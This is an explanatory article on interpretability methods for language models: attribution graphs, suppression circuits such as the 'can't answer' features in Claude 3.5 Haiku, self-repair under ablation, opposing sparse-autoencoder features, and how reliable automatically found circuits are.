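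Attribution graphs need a set of transcoders for the model, which can take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features, they estimate 3,844 hours. The open-source library circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs for open models with existing transcoders, so its users can skip this training, but the quality of the graphs still depends on the quality of the transcoders.

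Tracing through the model's own neurons requires no auxiliary networks, so there are no reconstruction errors. The edge formula is much the same, with the neuron's input and output vectors in place of the encoder and decoder. But a single neuron often has several unrelated functions, so the graph may be harder to read. In models such as Llama, each neuron also multiplies two inputs, so its activation does not split as neatly into contributions from earlier neurons.

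Researchers disagree about how large neuron graphs need to be. Marks and colleagues tested how well language models chose verbs that agree with their subjects. About 100 nodes, each an autoencoder feature or an error term, explained most of this behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma 2 2B. Explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Arora and colleagues reported in 2026 that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. The results may differ partly because Marks and colleagues count any single coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, even one that no activation function has made sparse. Tracing through MLP neurons may therefore be more practical than the comparison by Marks and colleagues implies.

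### Known names and "can't answer" features

The best-known case of one feature suppressing another comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study how the model avoids making up facts about unfamiliar people.

The researchers asked the model "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Michael Batkin is not a well-known athlete, and the model responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. When the researchers gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". A model trained to continue text naturally guesses here, because a sport usually follows such a phrase. Later training teaches the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant.

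In the graph for the apology, one group of features pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed it. The "can't answer" features got their input mainly from features that are active on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, and from features for unfamiliar names. Both sources seem to be on by default, the second whenever a name appears.

The researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive this time. The researchers traced these features back and found negative edges from two groups of features, one for known people and one for questions with known answers. Features related to Michael Jordan activated both groups.

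The features for conversations and unfamiliar names are promoters of the "can't answer" feature, and those for known people and answers are its suppressors. This is a same-target pair whose target is an internal feature rather than a word. The suppressors don't appear to be reactive, because recognising Michael Jordan, rather than the push towards "can't answer", activates them. On another prompt, features for known people and answers also lowered the "unfamiliar name" features, so suppression can weaken a promoter as well as the target.

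Having "can't answer" on by default makes sense for a model that has to deal with any possible name. Unfamiliar names far outnumber familiar ones, and the model can't have learned a separate response to each. With this default, it only has to learn which names should switch "can't answer" off. This explanation fits the graphs, but the study didn't test why the circuit formed.

To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activations of these features in the original model:

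- On the Batkin prompt, they activated the features for known people and answers. This inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
- On the Jordan prompt, they inhibited the "known answer" features. The model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty.
- On the Jordan prompt, they activated the "unfamiliar name" features. This was not enough to make the model refuse, which they had not expected.

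The first two results support the circuit, and the change in the answer is the most important evidence. The fall in the "can't answer" features is weaker evidence because, depending on where the researchers intervene, the method can guarantee that a direct edge has its predicted effect. The third result suggests that the push from unfamiliar names is weaker than the graph implies, or that recognising Michael Jordan easily overrides it. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

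The circuit may also explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the features for known people and answers were active, though more weakly than on the Jordan prompt. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. The inhibited features had apparently responded to a familiar name even though the model lacked the answer.

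The researchers chose these individual prompts because the method worked on them. They estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku contains this kind of suppression, but not how often that suppression determines whether the model answers.

### Suppressed features disappear from the graph

The "can't answer" case was hard to find because an attribution graph contains only active features. On the Jordan prompt, a graph traced back from "Basketball" therefore omits any "can't answer" feature that the suppressors have switched off, along with their negative edges to it.

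The same would happen in the earlier example if $S$ subtracted 3.5 instead of 1.8. The input to $T$ would be −0.5, its activation would be zero, and both edges to $T$ would disappear. A graph therefore shows the suppression of a feature only when the feature is still active. Words are a partial exception, because every word has a logit however strongly the model suppresses it. A researcher can choose a suppressed word as the target, but Ameisen and colleagues' influence score weights each word by its probability, so an unlikely word has little effect on the pruning.

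A researcher who knows which inactive feature to look at can trace it easily, because the formula for its input still works. Choosing that feature from tens of millions of inactive ones is difficult. In the "can't answer" case, researchers compared two similar prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looked for features that were active on at least one of them. This method requires a good guess about which change to the prompt will release the suppressed feature. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, which would switch off active features and look for inactive ones that then become active.

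Searching the weights instead of the activations doesn't solve the problem either. The dot product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector is available for every pair of features, whether or not they are active. But, as with neurons, many pairs have large dot products by chance and never affect each other in real text. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the dot product $V_{ij}$ between a source $i$ and a target $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active together:

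$V'_{ij} = \dfrac{\text{mean}[a_i\,a_j]}{\text{mean}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$

A suppressor that always switches off its target is never active at the same time as the target, so the numerator is zero and the filter removes the connection exactly when the suppression is complete. In a large sample of connections, the researchers found that strongly negative ones were much more prominent among all pairs of features than among pairs that were ever active together. Such connections could be accidents that never matter or suppression that always succeeds, and these statistics can't distinguish the two.

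### Suppression that redirects attention

Freezing the attention weights keeps the edge formula simple, but the resulting graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. A graph for the indirect-object task would show the name movers carrying a signal from "Mary" to the prediction of "Mary", but it would not show the S-inhibition heads turning the name movers' attention away from "John".

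Suppose a name mover adds 3.0 to the logit of a name that receives all of its attention. Without inhibition, it gives "Mary" and "John" half its attention each and adds 1.5 to both logits. If an earlier signal lowers the attention score of "John" by 3, the softmax gives "Mary" 95% of the attention, so the head adds about 2.86 to "Mary" and 0.14 to "John". The signal has lowered the logit of "John" by 1.36, but there is no negative edge to "John", because both edges from the names to the logits are positive when the attention weights are frozen.

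The graph would give a misleading picture of copy suppression. Head 10.7's pull on "love" could appear as a negative edge from the earlier "love" to the logit. The graph would show a push and a pull, but it would omit the link from the model's prediction to the head's attention, which makes the head respond to that prediction.

The graph can even merge the pair into a single edge. If a name mover copies "Mary" and adds 3.0 to its logit, while a negative name mover reads the same signal and subtracts 1.8, the graph adds the two routes together and shows one edge of +1.2 from the earlier "Mary" to the prediction. Ordinary interventions may not reveal this, because Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention weights fixed in those experiments.

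The team later extended the method to attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the formula for attention scores given earlier, which multiplies the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \left(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \dots$

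Here $i$ runs over the features at the current position, $j$ over those at the earlier one, and $v$ is a feature's decoder vector. The dots stand for terms involving constants and reconstruction errors. A positive term makes the head attend more to the earlier position, and a negative term makes it attend less. In the example with "John", the inhibiting signal would appear as a term of −3.

They also split each edge by attention head, which they call head loadings. If a source feature $s$ at one position contributes to a target feature $t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

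$a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right)\, \alpha_h$

where $O_h V_h$ is the head's $W_{OV}$ and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight. A name mover and a negative name mover that act on the same feature in the same layer would now have separate loadings with opposite signs, instead of one combined edge.

The clearest opposition the researchers found concerns true and false statements. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The original attribution graphs showed that features on "banana" contributed to both answers, but not why they supported "Yes" in one case and "No" in the other. The new method showed that different attention heads carried the signal. When the features for "banana" and the colour matched, they raised the attention of what the researchers call concordance heads and lowered that of discordance heads.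 When they didn't match, they did the opposite.

The researchers then changed the input to these heads at the position of the colour, strengthening a feature for "red" and weakening one for "yellow". The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". At the output, this is push-pull in the two-answer sense, because one set of heads supports "Yes" and the other "No". But the same pair of features raises one set's attention and lowers the other's, which an analysis with frozen attention would not have shown.

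The extension removes only part of the blind spot. It explains the score that a head gives to each position, but softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so a head can attend less to "John" simply because the score of "Mary" went up. The method computes the negative terms that would distinguish this case from a drop in the score of "John" itself. However, Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important terms, so researchers still have to search for inhibition by hand.

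Separating the heads also makes tracing harder, because the number of possible routes through attention heads between distant features grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers avoided this by using autoencoder features at every layer instead of transcoders, so that each edge spans only one layer. But the edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which brings back the problem transcoders were meant to solve, and an edge may hold only for very similar prompts. Other heads can also compensate for an intervention. In one experiment on copying a name, the researchers had to change the input to roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

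## How to test whether an opposing pair is real

Testing a suspected push-pull pair by removing one half and measuring the effect on the target can be misleading, because other components often change their outputs in response and offset part of the effect. This can make a strong promoter seem unimportant, or make two unrelated components seem to form a pair.

### Why removing the promoter misleads

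In the running example, removing the promoter of 3.0 lowers A's logit by only 1.2, because the reactive suppressor's pull of 1.8 disappears too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the hidden part self-repair:

$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta d$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in the token's logit and $\Delta d$ is the change in the removed component's own direct contribution. In the example, self-repair is $-1.2 - (-3.0) = 1.8$. A suppressor that pushes the logit down less after the removal is running the same computation on a smaller input, not fixing damage as the name suggests.

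Rushing and Nanda call this kind of self-repair "anti-erasure", and they count it only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If the suppressor only shares an input with the earlier component, ablating the earlier component lowers the logit by the full 3.0, so there is no self-repair.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, as noted earlier, relaxing suppressors account for 39% of the self-repair. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before they removed the three name movers ($x_c$) and afterwards ($y_c$). The share of self-repair due to head $c$ is

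$\dfrac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$

The 39% is the sum for the two negative name movers. Unlike these heads, backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads lower the right name's logit less and the backup heads raise it more, so either change could explain why the logit difference drops only a little.

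### Other causes of self-repair

The same two mechanisms occur in a much larger model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how every later layer's contribution to the top token changed. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed much more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top token's score, also lowered it less.

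In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, attention and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of the compensating after removals in early layers, but at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs suppressing the logit less.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to explain why suppression and backup are easy to confuse. One component writes $x$ and a later one writes $f$, so the output is $x + f$. If $f$ always equals $-x$, the output is zero with or without the first component. If $f$ is a perfect backup, normally zero but equal to the missing $x$ when the first component is removed, the output is $x$ either way. Removing the first component therefore doesn't change the output in either case, even though the later component suppresses it in one and backs it up in the other.

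Rushing and Nanda found a third cause, which involves no response from any head or neuron. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, so the divisor $s$ in the normalisation step shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. If the divisor falls from $s$ to $s'$, and nothing else reacts, the token's logit changes by

$\Delta z = \left(\dfrac{s}{s'} - 1\right) z + \dfrac{s}{s'}\,\Delta d$

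Suppose the token has a logit of 15, of which the removed head contributed 0.5. If $s/s'$ is 1.02, the remaining 14.5 grows by 2%, or 0.29. The logit therefore falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

Averaged over many layers and several models, this effect compensated for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where the head mattered most. The figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100%, and because elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, not of the head's contribution.

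They also looked for individual neurons that suppress less after a head is removed. In Pythia-160M, they removed a head just before the last MLP layer and, for each token, picked out the neuron that compensated most. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and it lowered the score less after the removal. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

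This is good evidence that opposing neurons respond to attention heads, but it doesn't establish stable pairs, because the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators for more than 16% of the tokens. Choosing the most extreme of several thousand neurons on every token will also turn up some that relax by chance. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer make small changes that largely cancel out. A claim about a particular head and neuron needs to be tested on prompts other than the ones that suggested it.

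Self-repair also varies greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeds the head's original contribution, so removing a head that directly promotes the correct token improves the prediction. A fixed correction factor therefore can't recover a promoter's contribution from the effect of removing it.

### A four-way test

A better test measures the target in four conditions: with both halves present, with each removed alone, and with both removed. The calculation below is simple arithmetic rather than a published protocol for language models. Let $y_{PS}$ be the target's logit with promoter and suppressor in place, $y_P$ with only the promoter, $y_S$ with only the suppressor, and $y_0$ with neither. The interaction is

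$I = (y_{PS} - y_P) - (y_S - y_0)$

The first bracket is the suppressor's effect with the promoter present, and the second is its effect with the promoter absent. The table gives the net effect on the target in each condition, again with a promoter of 3.0 and a suppressor of 1.8. A "fixed" suppressor has the same effect whether or not the promoter is present, as a shared-input suppressor does.

| Wiring | Both present | Promoter removed | Suppressor removed | Both removed | Interaction |
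|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive suppressor | 1.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Fixed suppressor | 1.2 | −1.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed suppressor, with a backup elsewhere | 1.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0 |

The last row shows why the fourth measurement matters. In this row, a separate backup component contributes 1.8 whenever the promoter is missing. The first three measurements are identical to those for a reactive suppressor, and only the one with both halves removed differs. The backup cancels out of the interaction because it is active in both conditions without the promoter. Any part of the model that adds the same amount in all four conditions also cancels out.

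Real suppressors may be partly reactive. If a suppressor's full pull is −1.8, and −1.0 of that depends on the promoter, removing the promoter leaves a pull of −0.8. The interaction is then −1.0, so 56% of the pull depends on the promoter. For an eraser that removes the whole signal, the interaction would be −3.0. The test still doesn't show whether other layers used the signal first.

A reactive pair has to show both a negative interaction and a rise in the target when the suppressor is removed from the intact model. The interaction alone is not enough. Suppose the second component is a backup that adds 1.8 only when the promoter is missing. The four values, in the same order, are 3.0, 1.8, 3.0 and 0, and the interaction is again −1.8, but removing the backup from the intact model does not raise the target.

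The calculation should use logits, because softmax introduces its own interactions. With a fixed suppressor, the probabilities of A over B in the four conditions are about 77%, 14%, 95% and 50%. These probabilities give an interaction of about 17 percentage points, even though the two components act independently. Benchmark scores such as accuracy have the same problem. Holding the divisor $s$ constant also helps.

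Existing results rarely include all four conditions. For example, the removals listed earlier for the indirect-object circuit don't include a measurement with both the name movers and the negative name movers removed. Suppressors may also compensate for one another's removal, as head 11.10 partly does for head 10.7. Such heads are better tested as a group, because testing one alone would understate the suppression.

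Even a clear result doesn't show that the suppressor reads the promoter's output directly. The signal could pass through components in between, or the promoter and suppressor could both feed a later component that responds to their combination. Testing the direct connection requires the intervention described earlier, which removes the promoter's signal only from the suppressor's input.

### When removal puts the model in an unusual state

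Ablation can produce activations that no text would produce. Training doesn't prepare a model for these, so its reaction may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were deliberately repairing themselves, but became more cautious when some of the effect turned out to be a by-product of normalisation.

The result of an ablation test can depend on how the component is removed. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda compared three methods on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output from unrelated text. For another head in that layer, setting the output to zero sometimes *raised* the right token's logit even though the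 head had been directly raising it, so this test alone would have made a promoter look like a suppressor. No later head or MLP could have caused the increase, because this model runs the last layer's attention and MLP in parallel.

Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation constant, using path patching (which changes less of the model), or avoiding zero ablation. If researchers instead replace the output with one from other text, the result depends on which text they pick. McGrath and colleagues found large differences between replacements and averaged over 15 of them.

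Opposing pairs are especially prone to this problem. Removing the promoter of a fixed pair leaves a pull of 1.8 with nothing against it, a state the later layers may never have received as input. If they react to it, the four-way test will show an interaction that the pair does not have. One safeguard is to weaken the promoter gradually. At 90% of its usual strength, the promoter adds 2.7, and a suppressor that cancels 60% of that should pull by 1.62 instead of 1.8. A response that appears with small changes is less likely to be an artefact of an unusual state than one that appears only when the promoter is removed entirely.

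A more general form of compensation could also imitate a pair. Under what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream by reducing its remaining error. Many components would then respond to a missing push, whichever component it came from. Some attention heads fit this hypothesis: when the researchers added a head's own output to its input, these heads contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. But other heads, including induction heads, don't seem to get such compensation, so the hypothesis is at best part of the explanation. A useful control is to remove another promoter of similar strength. If the suppressor weakens just as much, it responds to the prediction in general, as copy suppressors do, rather than to one particular partner.

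### Opposite features in an autoencoder

Some opposing pairs may be artifacts of the researcher's tools. Sparse autoencoders often learn two features whose decoder vectors point in nearly opposite directions. A push-pull circuit would explain this, but there are at least two other explanations.

An opposing pair may exist only in the autoencoder, where one feature cancels another's mistakes, and not in the language model itself. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the most frequently active features in autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The top ten often included pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions (cosine near −1). A feature for the first position in the text always seemed to have such an opposite, as did a feature for repetitive text, and the less active member of each pair seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectures, but did not test, that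 these pairs arise because training failed to find a better solution. For example, if the main feature is wrongly active at 0.5 on an unrelated token, an opposite feature at 0.5 restores the correct total of zero.

The other explanation is that the pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative. Feature activations in a standard autoencoder can't go below zero, so it may need one feature for positive values and another for negative values. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found evidence that frequently active features represent real directions in the model's activations. They took the features in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B that were active on more than 10% of tokens, deleted the directions these features span from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer features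 that were active this often. Deleting the directions spanned by the same number of less active features did not have this effect.

To find pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each feature $i$ a score based on its encoder vectors $e$ and decoder vectors $d$:

$\max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$

If both cosines are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Most of the frequently active features, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. This is strong evidence against the view that all such pairs are training failures, but it doesn't rule out that some also cancel mistakes.

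An easy check is to count how often both features are active on the same token. If one feature corrects the other, they should be active together. If they are the two directions of one quantity, only one should be active at a time. For example, a value of +2 would activate one feature and −2 would activate the other. In that case, neither feature counteracts the other, so the pair is not a real opposing pair.

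*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives mathematically when an optimal autoencoder splits a quantity into two features. Such an autoencoder uses one feature for a quantity that is zero more than half of the time and two opposite features for one that is seldom zero. The paper also cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that the pairs disappear if the autoencoder allows negative activations.

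In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder of this kind, in which one feature can be active in either direction. They tested it at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. It reconstructed the activations about as well as a comparable standard autoencoder with twice as many features (the share of variance explained differed by at most 0.025). Between 4% and 77% of its features were demonstrably used in both directions, depending on the place and the autoencoder's size.

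In a blinded audit, the two directions of a feature rarely had opposite meanings that a person could name, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". The same was true for the standard autoencoders. Sun and colleagues give an example of how loose the link between geometry and meaning can be. Two opposite features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to follow facts about a casino and a search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another.

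Wieciech and colleagues also found that changing one signed feature moved the model's behaviour in both directions, whereas a pair of "opposite" standard features did not give the same two-way control. If a signed autoencoder merges two features into one, there is therefore reason to doubt that they were separate mechanisms. The outputs of the model's own components are better evidence of whether an earlier head and a later neuron write along the merged feature's direction with opposite signs, which the merge doesn't settle.

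An autoencoder can also hide one half of a genuine pair. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a toy model whose true features were known. Two of them pointed in opposite directions (cosine −0.9998), and the autoencoder assigned both to a single feature. That feature lay almost exactly along the same line (absolute cosine 0.9997), but it was active for only one of the two, and ablating it had no effect on the other. Five such pairs accounted for all the features that seemed correctly recovered but had no effect when ablated. Toy models may exaggerate the problem, but the result shows the need to check when a feature is active and what removing it does, even when the geometric match is close.

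### Unique, consistent and specific circuits

Researchers increasingly search for circuits automatically, and several recent studies have examined how much such a circuit reveals. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so the correct answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D. They used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran the search three times for each of these five token sets in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

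The circuits for different bands had different connections. The researchers conclude that this is because the search samples from many interchangeable circuits, rather than because the models process rare and common tokens differently. Connections found only with one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task that requires two mechanisms, and the method detected the difference. The study did not examine token positions or features within a component, where differences could still exist.

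A search that returns a promoter and a suppressor on one run may return neither on the next. Opposing pairs are easy to lose this way because dropping both components can leave the output almost unchanged. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which gives a more stable result.

They also found that the usual way of evaluating a circuit can overstate its accuracy. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the connections the search selected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A test of a reactive pair must establish whether the promoter connects to the suppressor, but keeping every outgoing connection may include that one even if the search discarded it.

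Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They used six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and MLP layers as units and once with single neurons. They estimated importance in two ways, EAP-IG and RelP.

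| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Does removing a task's own circuit hurt it more than removing another task's? | Hardly | Much more |

For heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more under RelP. Most circuits shared the same MLP layers. A pair of heads or layers found on one task therefore probably does more general work, as head 10.7 does, so a drop in accuracy when the pair is removed is weak evidence that it is specific to that task. A pair of neurons, by contrast, may be specific to a task but take part in only a few of its examples, which fits the changing sets of neurons that Rushing and Nanda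 found.

The estimation method also strongly affected which components ended up in a circuit. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP layers found by the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that EAP-IG found for *different* tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Accepting an opposing pair that appears under only one method would be unwise.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

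One reason for such variation is that models often have several routes to the same result, and a search needs to keep only one of them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues address this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) by sorting the connections into a component according to how they combine:

- In an AND gate, the component affects the output only if all its inputs are intact.
- In an OR gate, one intact input is enough. Backup heads are a natural example.
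- In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

Running the search in two directions distinguishes AND, OR and ADDER gates. Noising starts from a normal run and disrupts one connection at a time. It finds AND and ADDER connections but misses many OR connections, because the alternative route still produces the output. Denoising starts from a disrupted run and restores connections. It finds OR and ADDER connections but misses many AND connections. A connection found only by noising counts as AND, one found only by denoising as OR, and one found by both as ADDER.

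Chen and colleagues found support for the AND, OR and ADDER labels by removing one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more than removing one.

None of the gates describes a suppressor, however. An ADDER gate has its largest effect when all inputs are present, but the target of a push-pull pair is highest when the suppressor is absent. The arithmetic of the four-way test shows which labels the two kinds of pair would get if the search tested each connection separately:

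| Connection to the target | Effect of removing it from the intact pair | Effect of restoring it alone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter, reactive pair | −1.2 | +3.0 | ADDER |
| Reactive suppressor | +1.8 | 0 | AND |
| Promoter, fixed pair | −3.0 | +3.0 | ADDER |
| Fixed suppressor | +1.8 | −1.8 | ADDER |

The reactive suppressor is labeled AND because it does nothing without the promoter, even though it lowers the target instead of helping to raise it. The labels don't distinguish these cases because Chen and colleagues measure the change in the output with KL divergence, which doesn't show whether the target rose or fell. Someone looking for push-pull circuits would also have to record the change in the target's logit.

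The AND label would be a useful hint that a suppressor is reactive, but it can be wrong. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising set and be mislabeled as AND. A fixed suppressor would then look reactive. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by giving both searches about the same number of connections.
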